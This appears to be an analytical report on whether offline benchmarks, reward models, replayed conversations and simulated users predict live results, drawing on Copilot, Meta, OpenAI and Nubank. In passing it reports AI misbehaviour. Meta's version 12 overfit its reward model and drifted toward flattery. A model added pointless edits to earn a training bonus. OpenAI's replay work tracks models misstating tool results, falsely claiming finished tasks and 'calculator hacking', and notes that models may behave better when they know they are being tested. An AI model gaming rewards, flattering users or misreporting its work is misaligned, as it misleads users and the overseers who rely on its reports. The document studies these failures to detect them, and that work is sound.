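Copilot's inline suggestions appear while a programmer types. The first part of Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports more than 61 billion successful model requests in 90 days. Three models used to produce the suggestions. The completion model continued the text at the cursor, another model proposed changes a few lines away, and the third proposed changes farther off. The editor always tried the completion model first, even when the programmer needed a correction. In one example, someone has typed "class Fa" in a program about feeding penguins. The completion model can only add letters, so it suggests "FastingPenguin". A model that can also rewrite text changes "Fa" to "Fish".

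The team replaced the three models with one in two phases. Phase 1 merged the two editing models, and phase 2 added completion. The team mainly aimed to match the old system's quality, not beat it, while making suggestions faster and the system simpler.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning runs | 173 | 35 | 208 |
| Candidates in A/B tests | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Completed A/B tests | 10 | 10 | 20 |
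| Released models | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes to the editor | 96 | 17 | 113 |

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team took a checkpoint every 100 training steps and ran it on 19 cases based on faults that staff had found in earlier versions. If a checkpoint did well, the team could test others near it, down to every tenth step. The two released models came from steps 690 and 590, so checking only every hundredth step would have missed both. Promising checkpoints went on to four larger benchmarks, then to internal use and human evaluation, and finally to A/B tests. The team introduced the 19-case check late in phase 1, so earlier candidates did not have to pass it.

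| Benchmark | How it works |
|---|---|
| Qualitative Must-Haves | an LLM judge passes or fails the model's response to each of the 19 cases |
| Simulation Tests | software replays recorded editing sessions and scores each suggestion against examples that people labelled good, acceptable or bad |
| Augmented HumanEval | the model fills a gap in existing code, and unit tests check the result |
| Output View Kind | software counts how often the model suggests something and in what form, without judging quality |
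| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | an LLM judge assesses suggestions in situations where the record shows how a user reacted to an earlier model |

Scores on the 19-case check varied between nearby checkpoints, ranging from 14 to 19 in the two runs that produced the released models. Some of this variation is probably chance. If a checkpoint had a 90% chance of passing each case, its score would typically differ from its average by about 1.3 cases. Choosing the best of many nearby checkpoints therefore favours lucky ones, and the team does not treat the chosen checkpoints' scores as independent evidence of quality. The team also did not require a perfect score for release. The phase 2 model fails one case by duplicating code, as did every other phase 2 checkpoint the team evaluated. The team released it after further testing suggested that the fault had limited impact.

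The A/B tests reported 12 metrics:

| Live metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions | four separate counts per user; "dismissed" means that the user explicitly rejected the suggestion |
| Retained characters, after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes | accepted text that the user has not reverted |
| Recurring engagement | the share of users who accept suggestions on at least two days |
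| Time to display and time to produce | the wait until the suggestion appears, and until the model responds |
| Output and prompt tokens | the length of the model's responses and of the requests to it |
| Cached share | the share of suggestions that the editor had already stored, so that it needed no new request |

### Faults that the metrics missed

In the second round of A/B tests, two phase 1 candidates met all the numerical criteria, matching the old models on the benchmarks and showing no problems in the live results. But further internal testing showed that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place. For example, a programmer might add a password field after the email field. The model would then repeat the change elsewhere in the file but put the password before the email.

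The team held these candidates back and turned the faults into test cases. It also collected 355 corrected examples for training and added a separate grader only for misplaced insertions. During the next stage of training, the share of insertions that passed this grader rose only from 73.2% to 76.9%. Those figures come from training examples, many chosen because earlier models got them wrong, so they don't measure how often users saw the fault.

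The misplaced lines may not have shown up in the live metrics because a suggestion counts as accepted even if the programmer then moves it by hand. The tests were also imprecise. In the final phase 1 test, users dismissed 16.0% more suggestions with the new model than with the old ones, with a 95% interval from 3.1% fewer to 35.1% more. The team correctly reported no significant loss, but the model would have failed a non-inferiority test that allowed at most 10% more dismissals. The clear gains were in speed and cost, with suggestions appearing 6.8% sooner and the model's responses 59% shorter.

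In phase 2, the live metrics were more useful. The team first switched off the separate completion model to see whether the phase 1 model could replace it. The phase 1 model had filled single-line gaps correctly 92.0% of the time on Augmented HumanEval. Yet users accepted 22.5% fewer suggestions (interval 11.2 to 33.7%) and kept 19.0% fewer characters after 30 seconds (interval 7.3 to 30.7%). The benchmark specifies where the model should write and runs the result. In the editor, the model must also decide whether to suggest anything and how much to write.

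The team suspected that the completions were too short, so it trained the model on longer ones and penalised incomplete ones. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters on an offline test, but five of the ten phase 2 candidates still had a significant fall in characters retained after five minutes. Most candidates rejected in phase 1 failed because of faults that people noticed, while most of those rejected in phase 2 failed on accepted suggestions or retained characters. If the team had skipped either kind of check, it would have released different models.

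### What Copilot's benchmarks predicted

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares benchmark scores with live results for the 20 completed tests. The table shows some of the rank correlations, most of which use eight to ten tests per phase.

| Offline measure | Live metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total score | accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
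| Simulation Tests, total score | dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of acceptances to rejections | dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of acceptances to rejections | characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line gaps | characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Number of responses with no edit | characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
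| 19-case check | characters retained after 5 minutes | – | 0.06 |

None of these was significant after correction for the number of pairs tested, so they are at best hints. The most worrying concerns the Simulation Tests, where candidates with higher scores tended to have slightly more suggestions accepted but many more dismissed. They also showed more suggestions, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.65. A model that makes more suggestions will find more of the edits expected in the test, but it will also interrupt people more. If this pattern is real, a team that chose the highest score would tend to pick the candidates whose suggestions users dismissed most.

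The Pseudo-Online Evaluation was the most useful guide to dismissals. Candidates with a better ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases, but the intervals are wide, from −0.95 to −0.09 in phase 1 and from −0.92 to 0.34 in phase 2. The test starts from real users' reactions, including rejections, so it can reward a model for making no suggestion. It did not predict how much text users kept. In phase 2, users tended to keep fewer characters from candidates with better ratios, perhaps because suggesting less reduces both unwanted and wanted text.

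The team had also tuned its training grader on the same examples, over 24 rounds. A candidate could therefore do well on this test partly because it had been trained to satisfy a similar judge. This does not account for the link with live dismissals, but it makes a high score less convincing by itself.

With so few tests, the team could easily miss a real relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, a team would need about 29 launches for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if it tested only that one pair. Each phase here had at most ten. Noise in the live results and the narrow range of candidates that pass through a funnel also weaken the correlations. The team sensibly kept the phases separate because their control groups differed, but candidates within a phase also differed in their editor settings.

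The benchmarks did help the team find bad training methods. At one point, the team gave models a bonus for proposing several edits at once, and some learned to add pointless ones, such as trivial comments. On the Pseudo-Online Evaluation, the median acceptance rate was 30.7% for nine candidates trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, but the team had seen the pointless edits directly and dropped the bonus.

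### The effect of the editor

Copilot users interact with a model through the client, the part of the editor that controls when suggestions are requested, how they appear and when they are removed. The team ran two A/B tests of the final phase 2 checkpoint, one of the model alone and one of the model with four changes to the client. The control group in both tests had the phase 1 model and the separate completion model.

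| Change from control | Model alone | Model and client changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% (0.0 to 24.4) | −10.1% (−19.9 to −0.2) |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% (−4.6 to 10.4) | +4.4% (−3.0 to 11.8) |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | −13.3% (−20.7 to −5.8) | −3.3% (−8.9 to 2.4) |
| Recurring engagement | +2.0% (−1.9 to 6.0) | +2.9% (0.4 to 5.4) |
| Time to display | −10.8% (−12.4 to −9.2) | −11.0% (−12.1 to −9.9) |

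With the checkpoint fixed, dismissals went from 12% above the control group to 10% below it. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the 12 metrics, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. The rise has a p-value of 0.049 and the fall has one of 0.045. The two tests also ran on different users at different times.

A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that the client matters. The new client could show an ignored suggestion again in a different form. The team randomly gave some users a version that blocked these repeats but kept the same model and the other three client changes. These users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions than users without the block (interval 13.5 to 31.3%), a difference that remains clearly significant after correction. This is the same group whose dismissals were 10.1% below control. Without the block, dismissals would therefore have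 been about 16% above control (0.899/0.776 = 1.16), so this one display rule changed an apparent loss into an apparent gain.

The old completion client removed its suggestions when the cursor moved, so much of this nuisance probably came from merging the models. Blocking the repeats fixed a problem with the new system, but it does not show that the model's suggestions had improved. A benchmark of the model could detect such a problem only if it also reproduced the client's behaviour over several moments of editing.

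Speed and display also affected how many suggestions people accepted. One of the client changes made responses faster by guessing how each would begin, because a model can check guessed text more quickly than it can write its own. When the team went back to an older way of guessing, suggestions took 11.4% longer to appear and users accepted 7.9% fewer. When the client waited for a whole response instead of showing it bit by bit, users accepted 10.2% fewer. Both drops are larger than the 4.4% rise in acceptances for the whole new system, which could be due to chance.

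### Different baselines and stronger claims

The phase 2 model's offline results look better than its live ones partly because the comparisons differ. Offline, the team compared it with the phase 1 model alone, and it scored higher on all three parts of Augmented HumanEval, including 82.3% against 75.9% on multi-line gaps. The live test was harder because it compared the phase 2 model with the phase 1 model and the completion model together.

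The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of a result. Ghost text is a suggestion shown in grey at the cursor, as completions are. Offline, ghost text made up 72.5% of the new model's suggestions, up from 47.5% for the phase 1 model. In the live test, users saw 12.2% less ghost text than the control group. Both results are correct, because the control group also had a completion model that produced only ghost text.

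Nobody compared the final system with the three models that Copilot started with. The changes from the two phases can't simply be combined, because the tests had different users and controls. If they could, the 16.0% rise in dismissals in phase 1 and the 10.1% fall in phase 2 would give 1.160 × 0.899, or about 1.04, putting dismissals roughly back where they started, with a very wide margin of error. We therefore can't tell from the team's data whether programmers now reject fewer suggestions than before the project.

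The public announcement in September, the second part of Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026), described significant "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". The later paper says that its results do not establish an overall improvement in response quality. It also reports a survey sent to about 200 of the most active internal users who had the new version, of whom 25 replied. Three thought that suggestions had become better than in previous weeks, 22 noticed no difference, and none thought they had become worse. The respondents knew that they were in an experiment, and no control group answered the same questions. The survey suggests that the new version did not make suggestions drastically worse, and perhaps that most users could not tell the difference.

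The evidence does support the claim that the company replaced several models with one, made suggestions appear about 11% sooner than with the phase 1 system, and found no clear loss in quality. That was close to the original aim. The new model is now available to paid Copilot users, according to Visual Studio Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

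### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta's team instead aimed to make conversations with AI characters more engaging. It built its chat model on Llama 3.1 70B, developing seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. It used all the stages of the pipeline, but not for every version. Human win rates are available only for versions 2 to 7, while full-scale live results begin with version 8.

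Before launch, human raters and a reward model each compared every version with the previous one.

| Version | Human win rate over previous version | Reward-model win rate over previous version | Human win rate over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 56.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 46.2% |

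*CharacterFlywheel* takes the human win rates as evidence of steady progress, since all six are above 50%. It gives no intervals for them, and single steps this small are hard to detect. Distinguishing a win rate of 50.2% from 50% would take about 240,000 independent comparisons. But six results in a row above 50% would happen by chance only one time in 64, and the comparison with GPT-4o also improved. Chaining the win rates from version 3 to version 7 with the Bradley–Terry model implies that version 7 should beat version 3 about 56% of the time, while the two versions' results against GPT-4o imply about 59%. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the progress was real.

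The reward model produced higher win rates than human raters did, averaging 56.3% compared with 51.3%. Noise in human judgements pulls their win rates towards 50%, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be because Meta trained the chat model to earn high scores from reward models, so part of each gain appeared only in those scores. The reward model also poorly predicted which versions people would like most. Its highest win rates were for versions 4 and 5, but among human raters version 4 had the lowest win rate and version 5 the second-highest.

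Only versions 2, 3 and 4 have both human ratings and live results, and their live tests were small. All three versions increased engagement. They ranked in the same order by human win rate and by the rise in messages or similar activity per active user, but the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

### Live engagement after launch

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each version after launch, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It reports two metrics. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user engages with the product, averaged over all users, including those who never engage. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who engage at all.

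Depth can mislead because it excludes inactive users, and the model may affect who becomes inactive. Suppose that, with the old version, five people send 100 messages each and five send 10 each, an average of 55. If two of the light users leave because they dislike the new version, and the other eight send as many messages as before, the average rises by about 20%, to about 66. Breadth would usually fall in this case, so it is safer to use the two metrics together.

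The table compares both with reward-model win rates. Meta had one reward model for internal conversations and another for users' conversations.

| Version | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9%* |
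| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero. Meta reports that seven of eight releases raised engagement. This is true of breadth and depth separately, but breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12, so six releases raised both. In four of those six, both intervals were above zero. This is still a high success rate compared with Spotify's, where 12% of tests end in a shipped improvement, although Meta had already filtered its versions before testing them.

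Across the eight releases, the correlation between the user reward model's win rate and the live result is about 0.50 for breadth and 0.11 for depth. With so few releases, the interval around 0.50 is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.9. Excluding version 12 raises the correlation with breadth to 0.85, so the reward model may have been a fairly good guide until training pushed its scores too high.

### Version 12

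Version 12, from November 2024, had a 70.7% win rate against its predecessor under the reward model for users' conversations, the best result of any release on that offline measure. Its win rate was 66.8% under a second kind of reward model, which evaluates both replies together, but only 43.7% under the reward model for internal conversations. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

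Meta's explanation is that training had overfitted to the reward model. A reward model learns from judgements of a limited set of replies and is reliable only for similar ones. As the chat model is trained to score higher, it produces more unusual replies, including some that the reward model overrates. Reward scores then show a large improvement that people don't experience. The low score on internal conversations was a warning, because a better chat model should have scored well with both reward models.

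*CharacterFlywheel* also attributes the failure to heavy use of emoji, but this is less certain, because its own table shows emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% for version 10 and 27.8% for version 1. The explanation and the table may be based on different prompts. The paper also cites the failure as a reason not to train chat models directly on predictions of user behaviour, such as a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where characters tend to say thank you and good night, so a model that learned to predict a thumbs-up learned to favour flattery.

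The size of the harm is also uncertain. The interval for depth runs from a 5.6% loss to a 0.2% loss, so it barely excludes zero, and a result this extreme could well occur by chance among 16 live results. Version 12 may have made no difference to users, but the offline test's prediction of a clear win would still have been wrong.

Meta then adopted a rule that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It reports that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and that engagement recovered. However, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations, so a strict 65% ceiling on that measure would have blocked it, even though it produced the largest gain in breadth. The ceiling would also have blocked version 11, released before the rule, which had a win rate of 66.5% and one of the largest gains in depth.

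Disagreement between the reward models looks like a better warning sign. They were 27 points apart for version 12, and the next-largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. Versions 8 and 12 were the only releases with an internal win rate below 50%, and also the only ones with a negative live result on either metric. But it is easy to find a rule that fits eight past releases, and only one of these was a clear failure. A company could treat a large gap between the reward models as a reason to run more human comparisons, rather than as proof that a candidate is bad.

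### Benchmarks that moved the other way

Meta's raters scored version 7 almost as highly as GPT-4o, but it did much worse than the Llama model it came from on standard benchmarks such as MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| MBPP | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
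| MMLU | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| GPQA | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |

Version 7 lost 17.5 points on MATH and 19.4 on MBPP. It scored 26 points below GPT-4o on MATH, yet raters chose its replies in 46.2% of comparisons between the two. These results are compatible because people who chat with a fictional character rarely need competition mathematics. A team choosing versions by these benchmarks would have kept the original Llama model, which was probably a worse companion.

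After version 7, scores on MATH, MMLU and GPQA partly or fully recovered while engagement kept rising, so the rise in engagement alone doesn't explain the earlier losses. MBPP scores fell further, and one of the lowest came from version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Meta had included general training data to protect these abilities, and changes to that mixture could have raised or lowered the scores.

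Offline measures that were more relevant to the product improved. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, according to an LLM judge. Following these instructions matters more than mathematics in a product where people design their own characters. The judge scored conversations in which staff and experts mildly challenged the characters, so the rate for ordinary users could differ.

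### What the two records can and cannot show

Copilot's record is better for studying whether benchmarks predict live results, because it includes 18 completed tests of candidates the team did not release. Meta's table covers only the version chosen at each step. Neither record shows how checkpoints that failed offline would have done with users. The Copilot team acknowledges that a badly designed 19-case check could remove strong candidates, but it has no live results to show how often this happened.

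The Copilot team chose its models using the same tests it used to report their benefits, so the winner's curse probably inflates the reported gains, as the team acknowledges. Meta's average gain may be more trustworthy because the table includes its failed release. Meta's eight changes would compound to a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. But Meta did not report results for a group of users who stayed on the old model throughout, so readers can't tell whether the gains lasted and added up.

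Other changes to the products make the causes hard to separate. In version 9, Meta let users ask characters for pictures, and it credits this feature with 1.7% more breadth, about the whole gain for that release. In version 10, characters began to send pictures unprompted, which Meta calls the main driver of that release's full gain, a further 2.1%. The characters' writing may have contributed little to either gain. At Copilot, the block on repeated suggestions shows that the client could matter more than the model.

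Both teams got clearer answers when they changed one thing at a time. Meta trained the same checkpoint on prompts from conversations with either its latest model or older versions. In an A/B test, training on the latest model's prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta can act on this result by using recent prompts again, whereas a gain from a release that combines new data, new training and pictures doesn't show which change to repeat.

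Each company also decided what counted as success. Meta chose engagement, which does not necessarily show that its characters were good for the people using them. GitHub changed which results it emphasized. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* promoted a new completion model with 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. In 2026, the headline result for the unified model was 10% fewer dismissals, while the estimate for retained characters was slightly negative. This may reflect a real change in priorities, since the team had come to see unwanted suggestions as a problem.

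Not all users share those priorities. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, report that some developers wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted Copilot to do more, so the company now lets them choose. An average across both groups can improve even when one group gets a version it likes less.

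## Replayed and simulated conversations before release

Copilot's most useful offline guide to dismissals was a test built from users' past reactions. Other companies try to reproduce whole conversations before any user tries a candidate model. In replay, the candidate continues real past conversations from a chosen point. In simulation, another language model simulates the user and sometimes the tools the candidate calls. Both methods cover far more of ordinary use than a hand-written benchmark does, but neither involves a live user who might lose patience and leave.

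### How OpenAI replays conversations

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation, although nothing plays the user and the candidate writes only one response per conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each one.
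2. Have the candidate write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an LLM judge with fixed instructions check each response for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare.

The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The team also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from employees, enterprise customers, and programmers using OpenAI's API or its coding tool Codex. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining traffic, which may contain fewer sensitive or complicated requests than the traffic as a whole.

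About 1.3 million conversations remained, from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The judge looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

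Models rarely recognise replay as a test, which gives it a clear advantage over most benchmarks. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with users. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared replay's predictions with the real rates of nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases, or 27 cases. They report that replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is 12 of 13 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 99%. Over all 27 cases, replay was right 20 times, or 74%. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before,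 was right in 7 of the 13 cases and 16 of the 27.

A team can't rely on the 92% before a release, because it knows only which changes replay predicts, not which rates will actually change a lot. In the published figures, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and had the direction right in 10 of those. In one serious miss, replay predicted that the rate of disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses.

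Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team registered its forecasts before looking at the results. It registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The team analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses.

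| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging harmful reliance on the assistant | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted the threefold rise in a form of dishonesty shown in the first row. But over all 20 behaviours, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore mainly useful for warning of large changes, and even then it can be badly wrong. For example, the rate of encouraging harmful reliance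 rose about 2.5-fold, while replay predicted a slight fall. The 92% figure excludes this behaviour because OpenAI's existing test doesn't cover it.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have detected it before release, according to the later analysis. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

### Where the errors come from

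To separate the causes of error, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Because the model had received these requests in real use, any large gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up caused most of the biggest errors, and without its faults the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference, since corrected, between the software they used to generate responses and ChatGPT's.

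Tools are a more lasting problem. A web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools. It gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to some services. A judge then had to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

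Old conversations also reflect what people used to ask. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The method still worked fairly well for ordinary chat. But for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours, probably because people rarely gave models long tasks with tools at that time. A company with recent data has a milder version of this problem whenever a new model leads people to try new things.

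OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For example, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### A replayed user cannot react

Suppose the company with the government-forms assistant replays a conversation in which someone asked where to enter rental income. The old version answered in 80 words, and the person wrote back, "Done, what's next?" The candidate answers in 200 words. The stored reply doesn't show how the person would have responded to the new answer, because they wrote it after reading the old one. A judge can check whether the new answer is correct, but not whether this person would have read it to the end.

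Another problem with replay is that the old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. If a candidate flatters people a little in every message, the judge would see only one of its replies, after several from a less flattering model. Replay also can't show whether the candidate would have kept people who gave up on the old model, because their conversations end where they left.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns. That is plausible for behaviours that a judge can detect in one response, such as an invented search result. Satisfaction and retention are harder to predict because they depend on what people do after reading. OpenAI's forecasts also face an easier check after release, because the same judge scores the responses from before and after. If the judge misses some kind of flattery before release, it will miss it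 afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate.

Replay can still help predict engagement if a company has enough past live tests. Meta's tool, described by Li and colleagues, starts from 4,832 conversations. An LLM judge reads each one in full and chooses the point where a better or worse response would matter most. The candidate model responds at that point, and a classifier trained on data from past users estimates how likely the user is to return. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests then converts these estimates into a predicted change in engagement.

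The team fixed this formula and tested its predictions against 113 later live comparisons between a candidate and a control. The tool scored 81% on a measure that combines the share of its predicted changes that the live tests confirmed with the share of significant live changes that it predicted. It never predicted a fall when the live test showed a significant rise, or the reverse. The classifier alone scored 34% and got the direction wrong 31 times, so fitting the scores to past live results greatly improved the predictions.

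This is good evidence that engagement is partly predictable offline, but the 113 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only eight experiments and often share a version. Agreement was also weaker when the two versions had similar capabilities, as they usually do in release decisions. Li and colleagues recommend using the tool to choose what to test live, but they still base launches on the live tests.

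### Nubank's judges and live results

Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, mostly in Brazil, uses language models to answer customers' questions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), one of two papers on this work, describes how the bank tests these models. Software removes or masks names and financial details in past conversations. LLM judges then score an agent's conversations on five points, such as whether it checked the delivery data or gave a concise answer.

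To build the judges, three analysts labelled each example, and the majority label was treated as correct. An optimiser then rewrote each judge's instructions so that its verdicts would better match the analysts' labels. On examples kept aside for testing, the judges agreed with the majority 73% to 89% of the time on the four points with published results. On the point where the judge scored 89%, always giving the most common verdict would have scored 78%. The difference is only three examples, because the test had 27 by the stated split. Different judge models also agreed closely with one another after the rewriting, but models can make the same mistakes.

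In A/B tests, the agent for questions about card deliveries raised the net promoter score by 37 points. This score is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service after a chat, and equals the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics. The self-service rate, the share of cases that customers finish without a human, rose by 29 points. The original version could only look up help articles and pass people to staff, whereas later versions could track a delivery and order a new card. Much of the gain probably came from these abilities. Careful offline testing may have helped the team build them well, but the A/B tests can't show how much.

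Gupta and colleagues also claim a "strong correlation" between offline scores and live results, based on the original version and ten others compared with it. They plot the relationship but give no coefficient, and they report no predictions made in advance. The plot looks encouraging, since the two versions with the biggest offline gains also had the biggest gains in customers' ratings, and one with almost no offline gain had almost none live. But the team kept adding tools and fixing faults from one version to the next, so both measures would tend to improve over time even if the offline score were poor at choosing between two similar versions. The team had also used the scores to drop weak variants, so the plot can't show how those would have done live.

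### How Nubank simulates customers

Nubank's second paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), adds simulated customers. It uses Snowglobe, a commercial simulator whose maker employs two of the researchers. Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also learn from past conversations. It generates possible customer goals and creates characters, each with a problem, a writing style and some account details. A character then chats with the agent. When the agent tries to look up a delivery or order a card, the simulator intercepts the request and returns a made-up result consistent with the conversation so far. The chat ends when the character has what it wanted, can't get it, or reaches a limit. LLM judges score the transcripts.

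The researchers checked the simulator on four versions of the card-delivery agent that were already in use, comparing judges' scores on 250 simulated conversations per version with their scores on 1,000 real ones. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. The simulator put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The correlation also doesn't show whether customers were satisfied, because both sets of scores came from judges. A simpler simulator, in which one model improvised the customer and another the tools, had a correlation of −0.09, so the design of a simulator may matter a lot.

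In the first of two live tests that followed, a new agent for all card problems beat the card-delivery agent by 36.7 points in net promoter score and 4.9 points in self-service. The simulation had instead compared the chosen version of the new agent with an earlier draft. It predicted fewer needless transfers to staff with the chosen version (16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the draft), but the live test did not check this.

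The second test better shows how simulation can be useful. Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to test 29 set-ups of freely downloadable models, far more set-ups than it could have tested on customers. The model it picked failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of these conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model, and the team reduced these failures by rewriting the instructions. In the live test, self-service rose by 8.8 points, with no clear change in customers' ratings. The simulations therefore helped Nubank find a good candidate and a fault worth fixing, although it didn't test any of the rejected set-ups live for comparison.

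### Simulated users are too easy to please

Nubank's simulated customers typically wrote 111 words per conversation, while real ones wrote 19. Studies that compare people with simulators on the same tasks find similar differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in 165 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study fixed some habits but made it less realistic overall.

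Simulators also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator was less accurate for the second group. It underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users but did with 31% of Americans. Some of that gap is due to selection, because a task counted as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, which would happen about a third of the time for a task with a true success rate of 20%.

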